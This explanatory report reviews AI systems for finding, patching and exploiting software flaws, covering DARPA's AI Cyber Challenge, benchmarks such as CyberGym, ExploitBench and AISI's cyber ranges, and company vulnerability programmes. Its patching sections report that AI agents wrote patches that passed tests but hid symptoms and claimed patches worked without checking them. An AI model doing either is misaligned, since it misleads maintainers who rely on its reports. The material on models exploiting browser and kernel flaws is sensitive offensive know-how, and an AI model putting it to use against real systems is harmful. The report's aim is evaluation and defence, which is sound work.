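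The organisers also reduced a team's score on each task according to the share of its submissions that were wrong. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, while one with 50% lost 6% of its points and one with 40% lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty equal to the error rate to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06 and 0.6⁴ about 0.13). Under such a rule, teams can make some guesses but lose many points if they flood the organisers with bad submissions.

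In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all seven teams. A rival's proof could therefore expose a patch that, like the 64-letter limit in the chat program, stopped only one crash.

The assessments are the contest's nearest equivalent to triage. The organisers sent 13 warnings, of which eight were real. 42-b3yond-6ug, a mainly academic team, had the best result, judging 10 correctly. A system that labelled every warning real would have got eight right, so this is a modest success on a very small sample.

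### What the systems found and fixed

In the final, the systems analysed about 54 million lines of code. The semifinal figures come from the award slides of Carney, DARPA's programme manager for the contest, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, and those for the final from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025):

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
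|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to a patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

DARPA published two sets of percentages for the final. Carney first announced that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, based on a total of 70. The contest's administrator later recounted the planted flaws and arrived at 63, so DARPA raised the figures to 86% and 68%. The numbers of flaws found and patched stayed at 54 and 43. DARPA's corrected announcement confusingly refers to "63 challenges", although 63 is the number of planted flaws, and describes 68% as the share of identified flaws that the systems patched. In fact, the systems patched 68% of all planted flaws and 80% of the 54 they found.

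Better AI explains only part of the large improvement since the semifinal. The final included only the seven best teams and gave them bigger budgets. The organisers had also changed a rule that a system must prove a flaw itself before getting credit for a patch. That rule had held back systems that were good at patching but poor at finding flaws.

The 86% also combines the results of all seven systems, counting a flaw as found if any one of them found it. No single system came close to finding 54. Team Atlanta, the winner, submitted 43 correct proofs, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Even if all 43 had concerned planted flaws, its detection rate would have been 68%. Its true rate was probably lower, because the slides credit the team with finding the most real flaws of any finalist. A company that installed one system should expect the lower figure, and would have to run several to get near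 86%.

### The real flaws

Because the programs were real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs. The project's maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the six C flaws. The teams produced 11 patches for these flaws, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of them patched, in 10 projects.

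These findings are the best evidence from the contest that the systems work on natural flaws, but they don't establish a detection rate. Many also look fairly minor. In most of the Java cases Zhang and colleagues describe, an input made the program run out of memory, which would normally stop the program without giving an attacker control of it. Some of the C flaws were potentially more serious, including memory overflows in curl and Wireshark.

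### What a success cost

The teams spent about $359,000 in the final, including about $82,000 on AI models. Carney put the cost of each success at about $152. DARPA compared this figure with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The comparison is too favourable to the contest. A company usually pays a bounty for a new, confirmed flaw in its real software, whereas the $152 is an average over proofs, patches, assessments and bundles, so a single flaw could produce several successes. The average is also hard to reconcile with the other published figures. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, but Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and that count includes wrong ones. Duplicates may explain the gap, since one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs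 of the same flaw.

Dividing the total cost by the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count gives a more useful figure of about $5,000 per flaw. This is high partly because seven teams paid to find many of the same flaws. Team Atlanta spent about $103,000, or $2,400 for each flaw it proved. None of these amounts includes the cost of the years of skilled work needed to build the systems.

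### How the leading teams combined AI models with older tools

All seven systems ran many fuzzers in parallel. Most also used AI models to write starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually as a short script that generates them. A fuzzer on its own rarely produces a valid PDF or spreadsheet, but a model that has read the code can work out the format. Five teams also had models write proofs directly. They gave failed attempts to the fuzzers, because an input that almost triggers a flaw is a good starting point for random changes.

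| | Team Atlanta | Trail of Bits | Theori |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Atlantis | Buttercup | RoboDuck |
| Final score | 392.8 | 219.4 | 210.7 |
| Correct proofs | 43 of 43 | 28 of 31 | 34 of 55 |
| Correct patches | 31 of 37 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 63 |
| Spent in the final | $103,300 | $39,600 | $31,800 |
| Prize | $4 million | $3 million | $1.5 million |

Team Atlanta, a group from three universities and Samsung Research, included in its system, Atlantis, almost any technique that found something the others missed. Atlantis had several independent bug-finding modules that shared promising inputs. One used a solver to find inputs that reach new code. For patching, Atlantis had eight different AI agents and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed its checks.

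For Buttercup, Trail of Bits' engineers broke the work into small, fixed steps and used AI models only where conventional tools fell short. The system did much of its searching by fuzzing. For patches, one agent looked for the cause of the flaw, another chose a strategy, a third wrote the change and a fourth studied any failures. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones were good enough for well-defined steps.

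Theori, a firm with staff in the United States and South Korea, gave AI models the most freedom of the three. Its system, RoboDuck, started with a list of suspected flaws from a model and a static analyser called Infer. To shorten the list cheaply, it used the probabilities that a model assigned to its own answers as a measure of confidence. One agent then tried to find an input that reached the suspicious code, and another tried to make that input cause a crash. RoboDuck could also submit a patch for a flaw it had not triggered, but only after waiting at least 45 minutes.

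### How much the AI models added

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate AI's contribution from that of ordinary fuzzing by running parallel fuzzers alone on the planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed. Fifteen were in tasks with a proposed code change, where a model could read the change and write an input aimed at it. Others required an input that followed a complicated format or survived a transformation such as compression.

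The authors credit AI models with most of this advantage. One piece of evidence comes from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, which added only AI models to basic parallel fuzzing and still solved several flaws that the fuzzers missed. But the authors didn't rerun the systems with the AI switched off, which would have been the cleanest test, and a longer fuzzing run might have found more flaws.

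Basic techniques could find roughly half of the planted flaws. The organisers made some of them easy on purpose, to test patching and the removal of duplicates. 42-b3yond-6ug's system searched for flaws mainly by fuzzing, with AI models only in supporting roles, yet it submitted about 41 correct proofs, two fewer than Team Atlanta. The 86% therefore measures AI and fuzzing together, and fuzzing could account for a large part of it.

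The models were from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and newer ones are much better at this work. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but think fuzzers and other conventional tools will remain useful because models still produce false information and give different answers on different runs.

### Why Team Atlanta won and what failed

Reliability explains most of the difference in scores. Team Atlanta's system kept scoring through all seven phases of the final. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but their scores levelled off after the third and fourth phases. The likely cause was a Wireshark task in the third phase that needed about a terabyte of disk space for its compiled files. This is partly a guess, because the teams sent the organisers only some of their logs. Team Atlanta also stresses how much the contest depended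 on reliable engineering.

Other teams lost points to ordinary software bugs. Lacrosse's system, which came last, stopped working after its central scheduler ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points to a fault in its submission code, so it finished sixth despite all its proofs. Even Atlantis failed without warning on every task based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

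Trail of Bits took second place ahead of Theori because its submissions were more accurate. Theori had more correct proofs, more correct patches and more points before penalties. But it lost 16.3 points for wrong submissions, most of which came in bursts on a few tasks, and finished 8.7 points behind.

Some flaws that a plain fuzzer could find got past every system for similar reasons. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run, but the systems ran each input once and so threw away valid proofs of it. Other flaws were so close together in the same function that the systems merged them as duplicates. These failures are weak evidence of how well AI models understand code, so the detection rate probably understates what the same models could have done in more reliable systems.

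A few planted flaws defeated both the AI models and the fuzzers. To trigger one flaw in curl, an input had to contain correctly encrypted data, and the models kept getting the calculation wrong. In PDFBox, several flaws made the program hang. Once a system had triggered one, the program kept hanging at that point, which hid the others.

### Patches that passed the tests but were wrong

To study patching separately, Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI agents in the laboratory and reviewed the results by hand. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of the 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code were wrong, as were 26 of the 57 from an agent that Team Atlanta had used. Le and colleagues, using a different method, found a similar failure rate of about a third.

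The wrong patches often treated only the symptom. For example, when a program got stuck in an endless loop, an agent would limit the number of repetitions without fixing the mistake that caused the loop. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error the tests didn't check for.

The contest systems mostly did better than these two agents. About one in six of Team Atlanta's patches failed, and one in five of Trail of Bits'. All 11 patches from the academic team Shellphish were correct. This may be because its system fuzzed every patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, but the team may also have had easier flaws to fix. The 43 patched flaws each had at least one patch that met the organisers' standard.

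### What happened after the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with a limit of $10,000 per project. When the programme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The agencies had paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw.

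These 83 flaws show that the systems can find natural flaws in widely used software, which the contest left in doubt because its flaws were planted. But the teams had months to adapt their systems and could choose their targets. The total also doesn't show how many of the flaws were serious or how many users have installed a fix.

DARPA has published the code of the finalists' systems in a public archive. The clearest evidence that these systems are being used comes from the teams that built them. Theori sells vulnerability searches using a system called Xint and has found flaws in the databases Redis, Postgres and MariaDB. Trail of Bits works mostly on open-source software, but is also working with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. It had to build an entirely new system for the devices because their software usually comes as machine code without the source code.

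The contest was meant to help operators of critical infrastructure, but they have been slow to adopt its systems. Theori's Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with fewer than five operators. Some don't see how the systems would fit their equipment, some believe their own security staff are enough, and others can't get permission.

The systems also need changes before they are useful outside the contest. They have to write reports for people, not just produce data for a scoring program, and they have to accept a wider range of software. The teams released versions built for large cloud installations, which most small projects don't have. Team members told Cybersecurity Dive that their tools are still far cheaper than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, with which they compete, but they offered no side-by-side test of cost or results.

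## Tests of AI models on known flaws and simulated networks

Researchers and AI developers test new AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks they can reuse, because a contest like the AI Cyber Challenge takes years to prepare. Most of the tasks use flaws that maintainers have already fixed, so the researchers know the right answer, but the model may have read about the flaw during training.

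The main benchmarks test whether a model can reproduce a flaw, patch it or turn it into an exploit. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has models attack whole simulated networks.

### Reproducing a known flaw

For *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, an agent gets a description, usually about 24 words long, and the project's code from just before the fix, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. An ordinary program then runs this input on the code from before and after the fix. The agent succeeds if the old version crashes under a checker such as AddressSanitizer and the fixed version doesn't. The run on the fixed version shows that the agent triggered the right flaw, not another one.

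Scores have risen quickly. In 2025 the best result on the full set was 17.9%, from Claude Sonnet 4, while GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview on the full set with one attempt per task, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which compiles published scores. OpenAI claimed the lead in June with 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, ahead of 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Lushbinary's *GPT-5.5-Cyber vs Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's 1.8-point lead is about 27 tasks, too few to show much unless both companies used the same harness and budget.

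CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can confirm a flaw, since the description already gives the flaw's type and rough location. Confirming flaws is still useful work. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from public reports.

The researchers also tested whether models with higher CyberGym scores are better at finding new flaws. They ran two models on the current versions of 431 projects without giving them descriptions of the flaws. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, which they traced to 22 separate, previously unknown flaws, and GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, which they traced to seven. GPT-5 had also scored higher on the benchmark. This is encouraging, but two models are too few to show how closely the scores track real discoveries.

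### Finding and patching in one run

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests more of the process, with 920 flaws from 139 projects. In the full version, the agent receives the code but no description of the flaw. It must find a flaw, then write an input that triggers it and a patch that stops the crash without failing the project's tests. In an easier version, the agent starts with a crashing input and a crash report and only has to write the patch. Each attempt normally ends after 90 minutes or $10 of model use.

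| Model and harness | Patch only | Full task, any flaw | Full task, the known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 87.1% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 84.1% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The models are almost equal at patching once they have a crash to work from, but they differ much more in how often they find a flaw within the cost limit. Claude Opus 4.6 trails GPT-5.4 under that limit but nearly matches it without one, so the ranking under the limit partly reflects each model's price.

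The last column comes closest to the detection rate in the AI Cyber Challenge. The column probably understates what the models can do, because an agent can pass by fixing the first flaw it finds and has no reason to look for the one the researchers intended.

### How many of the patches are correct

A patch counts towards GPT-5.4's 87.1% if it stops the crash and passes the project's tests. Shi and colleagues noticed that a small fraction of successful patches only add a guard at the point of the crash and leave the underlying mistake in place. They still count these as successes, but recommend that people review every patch.

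Stricter checks have found far more failures. Le and colleagues found that about a third of the patches in their study failed, and Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed patches by hand, found that about four in ten did.

If a third of GPT-5.4's successful patches were also wrong, its score would fall from 87% to about 58%. The true figure could be higher, because Shi and colleagues took their tests from the repaired version of each project and an expert checked that the tests covered the code around the flaw. But without a review of the patches by hand, 87% is best read as an upper limit on the share that are correct.

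### Turning a flaw into an exploit

A flaw that only crashes a program is usually less serious than one that lets an attacker take control. Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure how far a model can get towards taking control.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests AI agents on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The agent receives the official patch, which reveals where the flaw is, and has 300 turns to exploit the unpatched version. Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 graded steps, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. Software checks every step, without an AI judge. For steps that require control over memory or the program, it uses random values that change each round, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or copying an old answer.

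All nine models reached the flawed code in nearly every case. Counting the best of three runs, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. The other eight models, which were publicly available at the time, didn't do this with any of the flaws. GPT-5.5, for example, triggered 27 of them but gained only partial control. A test that counted every crash as a success would have shown a much smaller gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

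*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to obtain a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorised code. An AI judge then checks whether the agent used the intended flaw.

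The researchers first switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on:

| Model | Solved with defences off | Also solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, so the higher numbers overstate the danger to a well-configured computer. However, when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks after the first two. An unknown number of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

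Mythos Preview's lead depends partly on the scoring. It obtained 226 secrets and GPT-5.5 obtained 210, but the judge disqualified many of these because the agent had used a different flaw from the one being tested. Disqualifying them makes sense in a test of one particular flaw, but an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

By September 2026 newer models had surpassed these results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 70% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. OpenAI tested Astra without the safeguards that make the released version refuse to write exploits.

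The ExploitBench percentages may not be directly comparable with the earlier 18 out of 41. A score of 78.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of flaws, which suggests that OpenAI averaged several runs or gave partial credit.

Both AI companies have a stake in these benchmarks. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, then cited them as evidence that Mythos Preview was the strongest model. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, although their academic co-authors designed the benchmark. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview, the only model to receive adjusted instructions.

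### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. The best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model begins with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

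Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. In April 2026, it finished three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, up from two in the first results, which Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covered.

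Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference of three or more successes would occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. Results on AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, are better evidence of improvement. The April version couldn't complete it, while the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

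In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. GLM-5.2 got about as far through The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse, but a full run cost about $1.19, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus 4.5.

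The ranges are much easier to attack than a well-defended company network. Nobody monitors them or tries to stop the attack, and the model is not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has gained access. AISI is developing ranges with active defences.

AISI also has about 95 shorter tasks that test single skills, such as analysing a program without its source code. It uses them to estimate the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, but AISI can't tell by how much, because only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more and both models solve nearly all of them.

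### Does the model or the harness do the work?

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. To separate their effects, researchers can run one model in several harnesses or several models in one harness.

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. In Shi and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of the full tasks in Claude Code but 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. OpenHands used up its budget and the model's context window sooner because it tended to load entire files, while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines. Wizwand's *Security Analysis on CyberGym*, a table of published results, lists GPT-5 at 60.2% in the SageAgent harness and 39.4% in OpenHands, even though the model used more reasoning effort in OpenHands.

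The effect isn't always this large. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four harnesses with similar budgets, the scores were about the same. But the harnesses solved different tasks, and together they solved 18.4% of them all, nearly twice as many as the best one alone. A company might therefore gain more by adding a second harness than by replacing its first.

Advice from the harness can also help one model and hurt another. Lee and Brumley added reminders during the run, such as one to submit partial work. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside V8 on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

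ExploitBench provides the clearest test of the models themselves because its main comparison gave every model the same instructions, tools and number of turns. Mythos Preview exploited 18 flaws, while the public models exploited none. The harness mattered far less than the model for this kind of work. Running GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own Codex harness cut the cost per attempt from $51 to $10 but produced only one full exploit.

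### Is Mythos better than other models?

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do, but he gave no test results. One reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data that Anthropic had withheld. Schneier also complained that Anthropic had withheld the data.

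Schneier wrote about finding flaws, and ExploitBench tests something else, because it gives the model the flaw's location. Its results would contradict him if he had meant security work in general, at least for the models available in May 2026. On two tests closer to his point, Mythos Preview had little or no lead over GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch, though AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% in April. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on AISI's ranges, but those test whole attacks on networks, not the search for flaws in code.

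A proper test of Schneier's claim would have Mythos Preview and its rivals search the same large programs for unknown flaws, using the same harness, and none of these tests did that. His disagreement with Anthropic is also narrower than it seems, because the company accepts that public models can already find large numbers of flaws. It claims an advantage mainly in finding the most sophisticated flaws and in developing exploits.

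A related claim is that small, cheap models are as good as large ones. In a table from the testing company Vals AI, GPT-6 Luna scored 76.3% at a listed cost of $0.13, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.6% at $4.17. But 18 models in the table scored within six points of each other, so the test may not distinguish well between good models. Refusals may also have lowered some scores. The Opus 5.5 entry is labelled "CVP", which probably refers to the Anthropic programme that relaxes safeguards for approved security researchers. The entry for Fable 5.1, which scored lower, doesn't have that label.

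Tests with a common harness suggest that the gap between models depends on the length and difficulty of the task. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, and on tasks that both always solved, it cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. In ExploitBench, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered only five flaws and gained no control on any, while the larger Opus 4.7 triggered 24 and gained some control on 12.

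### How pointing at the flaw inflates a score

A small model can also match a large one because the tester has already done the hardest part. Suppose there are 100 programs, each with 200 functions, and one function in each program is flawed. A model has time to read 20 functions per program. It recognises the flaw 60% of the times it reads a flawed function, and it wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions it reads. When the model chooses which functions to read, it reads the flawed one in 30 of the 100 programs.

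The tester can leave the model to search the whole program, name the file that contains the flaw (with 20 functions) or show it the flawed function alone:

| What the tester provides | Programs in which the model reads the flawed function | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program | 30 | 18 | about 99 | 15% |
| Name of the file | 100 | 60 | 95 | 39% |
| Flawed function only | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

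The model is the same in every row. It finds more than three times as many flaws when told which file to check. Showing it only the flawed function also removes every false alarm, because there are no functions without flaws for it to flag.

Suppose a stronger model is no better at recognising a flaw but is better at choosing where to look, so it reads the flawed function in 90 programs. It would find 54 flaws in the whole-program test, three times as many as the weaker model. If the tester showed both models the flawed function, each would find 60.

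Real tests show the same effect. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the flaws from the code alone and about 9% when it also had a description of each flaw. The success rate rose again when Wang and colleagues added the location of the crash and the official patch. Tests with hints are still useful, since maintainers often have to reproduce a flaw that someone has described to them. But their scores don't show how well the model would search a program for flaws by itself.

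### Flaws the models may have seen

Researchers can check whether a model is remembering old flaws by comparing its results on flaws that became public before and after its training data ends.

Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between four models' results on older and newer flaws in CyberGym, and Shi and colleagues found none for two models. These results are only weak evidence that models do equally well on both. GPT-4.1, for instance, reproduced 9.7% of the older flaws and 5.6% of the newer ones, but with only 142 newer flaws, that gap could be real or due to chance. In Shi and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on old and new flaws.

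OpenAI tested newer models on a second version of ExploitBench, which it built from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The models may have remembered the older flaws, which could explain much of the drop, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. In either case, Astra's perfect score on the original benchmark is a poor guide to how it would do on a newly disclosed flaw. Astra did find and exploit two previously unknown flaws during this test, which it can't have remembered from published reports.

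Some testers now adjust scores for memorised answers. Endor Labs, which sells security software, describes its benchmark in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The benchmark scores a model and its harness together, and Endor Labs deducts points where an answer seems to come from memory. It deducted nothing from Astra but marked down several runs of Anthropic's models.

### Repeated attempts and uncounted false alarms

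Models usually score higher when they can try again. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Shi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, with an explanation of what went wrong, and its success rate rose from 34.1% to 41.2%.

Whether this is fair depends on how the model would be used. A company scanning its own code can run the model as often as it can afford, but an intruder in a guarded network may lose access after one mistake. If each attempt on a simulated network succeeds 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success, but only if nobody reacts to the failures.

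Most of these benchmarks also don't penalise false alarms. On CyberGym, an agent can submit several failed inputs and still get full credit if a later one works, so a score of 85% doesn't mean a true-positive rate of 85%. Shi and colleagues found that agents claimed a patch worked without having checked it. The benchmark's software rejects such claims automatically, but a maintainer would have to spend time on them. The AI Cyber Challenge did deduct points for wrong submissions.

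CyberGym and its extension also concentrate on memory errors in C and C++, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles logic errors.

One way to avoid several of these problems is to test models on real systems in which nobody has planted a flaw or marked out a route. The security testing company Irregular does this in a benchmark called FrontierCyber, where a model may have to find a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic setting. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

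| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra is clearly the stronger model here too, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty ratings don't match how hard the challenges were for the models.

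## The large vulnerability-finding programmes and their own figures

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google run programmes that use AI models to search real software for flaws. The programmes differ mainly in who runs the model, who checks its findings and who has to fix the flaws.

| Programme | Who runs the model | Who checks the findings | Who makes the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, partners' own software | The partner | The partner, sometimes with outside help | The partner |
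| Project Glasswing, open-source software | Anthropic | Outside security firms, or only the maintainers | The maintainers |
| OSS Scanner | Anthropic | The maintainers | The maintainers |
| Claude Security | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| Daybreak's Defense Factory | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| MDASH pilot | Microsoft | GitHub and Microsoft staff | The maintainers, with a suggested fix |
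| Google's patches for OSS-Fuzz projects | Google | Google's engineers | Google writes it and the maintainers decide whether to accept it |

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OSS Scanner

In Project Glasswing, partner organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searches open-source projects. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

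In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as mostly providers of critical infrastructure, such as power, water and health care. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets the model.

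Six outside security firms hired by Anthropic reproduce each finding from its open-source searches, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainers. This work is slow. By October 2026, people had reviewed only about 6,000 of the more than 29,000 candidate flaws that Anthropic's models had produced, according to the company's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

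OSS Scanner, the service Anthropic launched in that announcement, skips the review and sends reports straight from the model to maintainers who sign up for free scans. To join, they submit a file describing their project and an isolated test environment with no internet access. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), they can also specify which inputs to treat as hostile and what kind of patches they want. Maintainers had submitted 116 applications by launch.

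The 90-day deadline for publication applies to an unchecked report only if Anthropic later confirms the flaw and notifies the maintainers. Projects can pause the reports or go back to receiving only checked ones.

Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is for established projects that matter to many users and can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so the projects with the fewest people stand to gain the least from it.

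Anthropic pays for the scans through its Defender Advantage Fund, which it set up in August with $35 million in Claude credits. It had earlier donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for a model to write patches, but not for a maintainer to review them. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) makes this objection and says the fund mainly helps projects that already have people to run it.

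### OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has a tool called Defense Factory that repairs flaws and tests the patches. It works alongside another tool, Red Team, whose agents study a web application's source code, look for ways to attack it and confirm the flaws they find. The agents can also check reports from other scanners or bug bounty hunters, and they test whether a patch blocks the original attack. Help Net Security describes Red Team as an early-access product.

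In June 2026 OpenAI added Patch the Planet, an initiative to help open-source projects deal with bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer must review every flaw that an automated system finds in other people's software before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI usually publishes a flaw only with the maintainer's consent, whereas Anthropic normally publishes after a set delay. OpenAI's published reproduction and duplicate rates come from a search of its own systems, so they are weak evidence of how useful its reports are to outside maintainers.

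Microsoft's system is called MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". It uses more than 100 specialised agents and several AI models, and the agents debate whether a suspected flaw is real, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some of its developers came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge. When Microsoft (2026) announced the system in May, its own security engineers were using it and a few customers were testing it privately.

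Microsoft and GitHub, the code-hosting site it owns, then tried MDASH on six open-source projects, including the image-processing tool ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model made the first scan, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes. The manual checks took about two days per project. All six projects had already received support from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

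In March 2026, Google promised to offer open-source projects two AI tools it already used on its own systems, Big Sleep for finding flaws and CodeMender for fixing them, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source 'AI slop' reports*. At the same time, a group of companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic pledged $12.5 million for open-source security. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, warned that grants alone wouldn't solve the problems that AI tools were causing for security teams.

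Popa and Flynn reported in October 2025 that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in about six months. This figure is more useful than a count of suspected flaws because it measures completed repairs. But it doesn't give a success rate without the number of patches that failed or that maintainers rejected.

Google also sends AI-written patches to projects that use OSS-Fuzz. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that the patches cover only memory errors in C and C++. Google follows each project's rules on AI contributions, and during the trial period its engineers review every patch before sending it.

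### Who may use the strongest models

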